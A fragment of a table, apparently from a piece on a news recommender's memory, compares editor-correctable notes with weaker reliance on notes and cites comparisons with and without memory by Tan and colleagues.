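| Notes the editor can correct | Readable notes linked to their effects | Occasional checking | Indirect, from the same news recommender | Fully |
| Weaker reliance on notes | A second selection without inferred preferences | Some stories that correct notes would exclude | Comparisons with and without memory by Tan and colleagues | In part, because the model's own habits remain |
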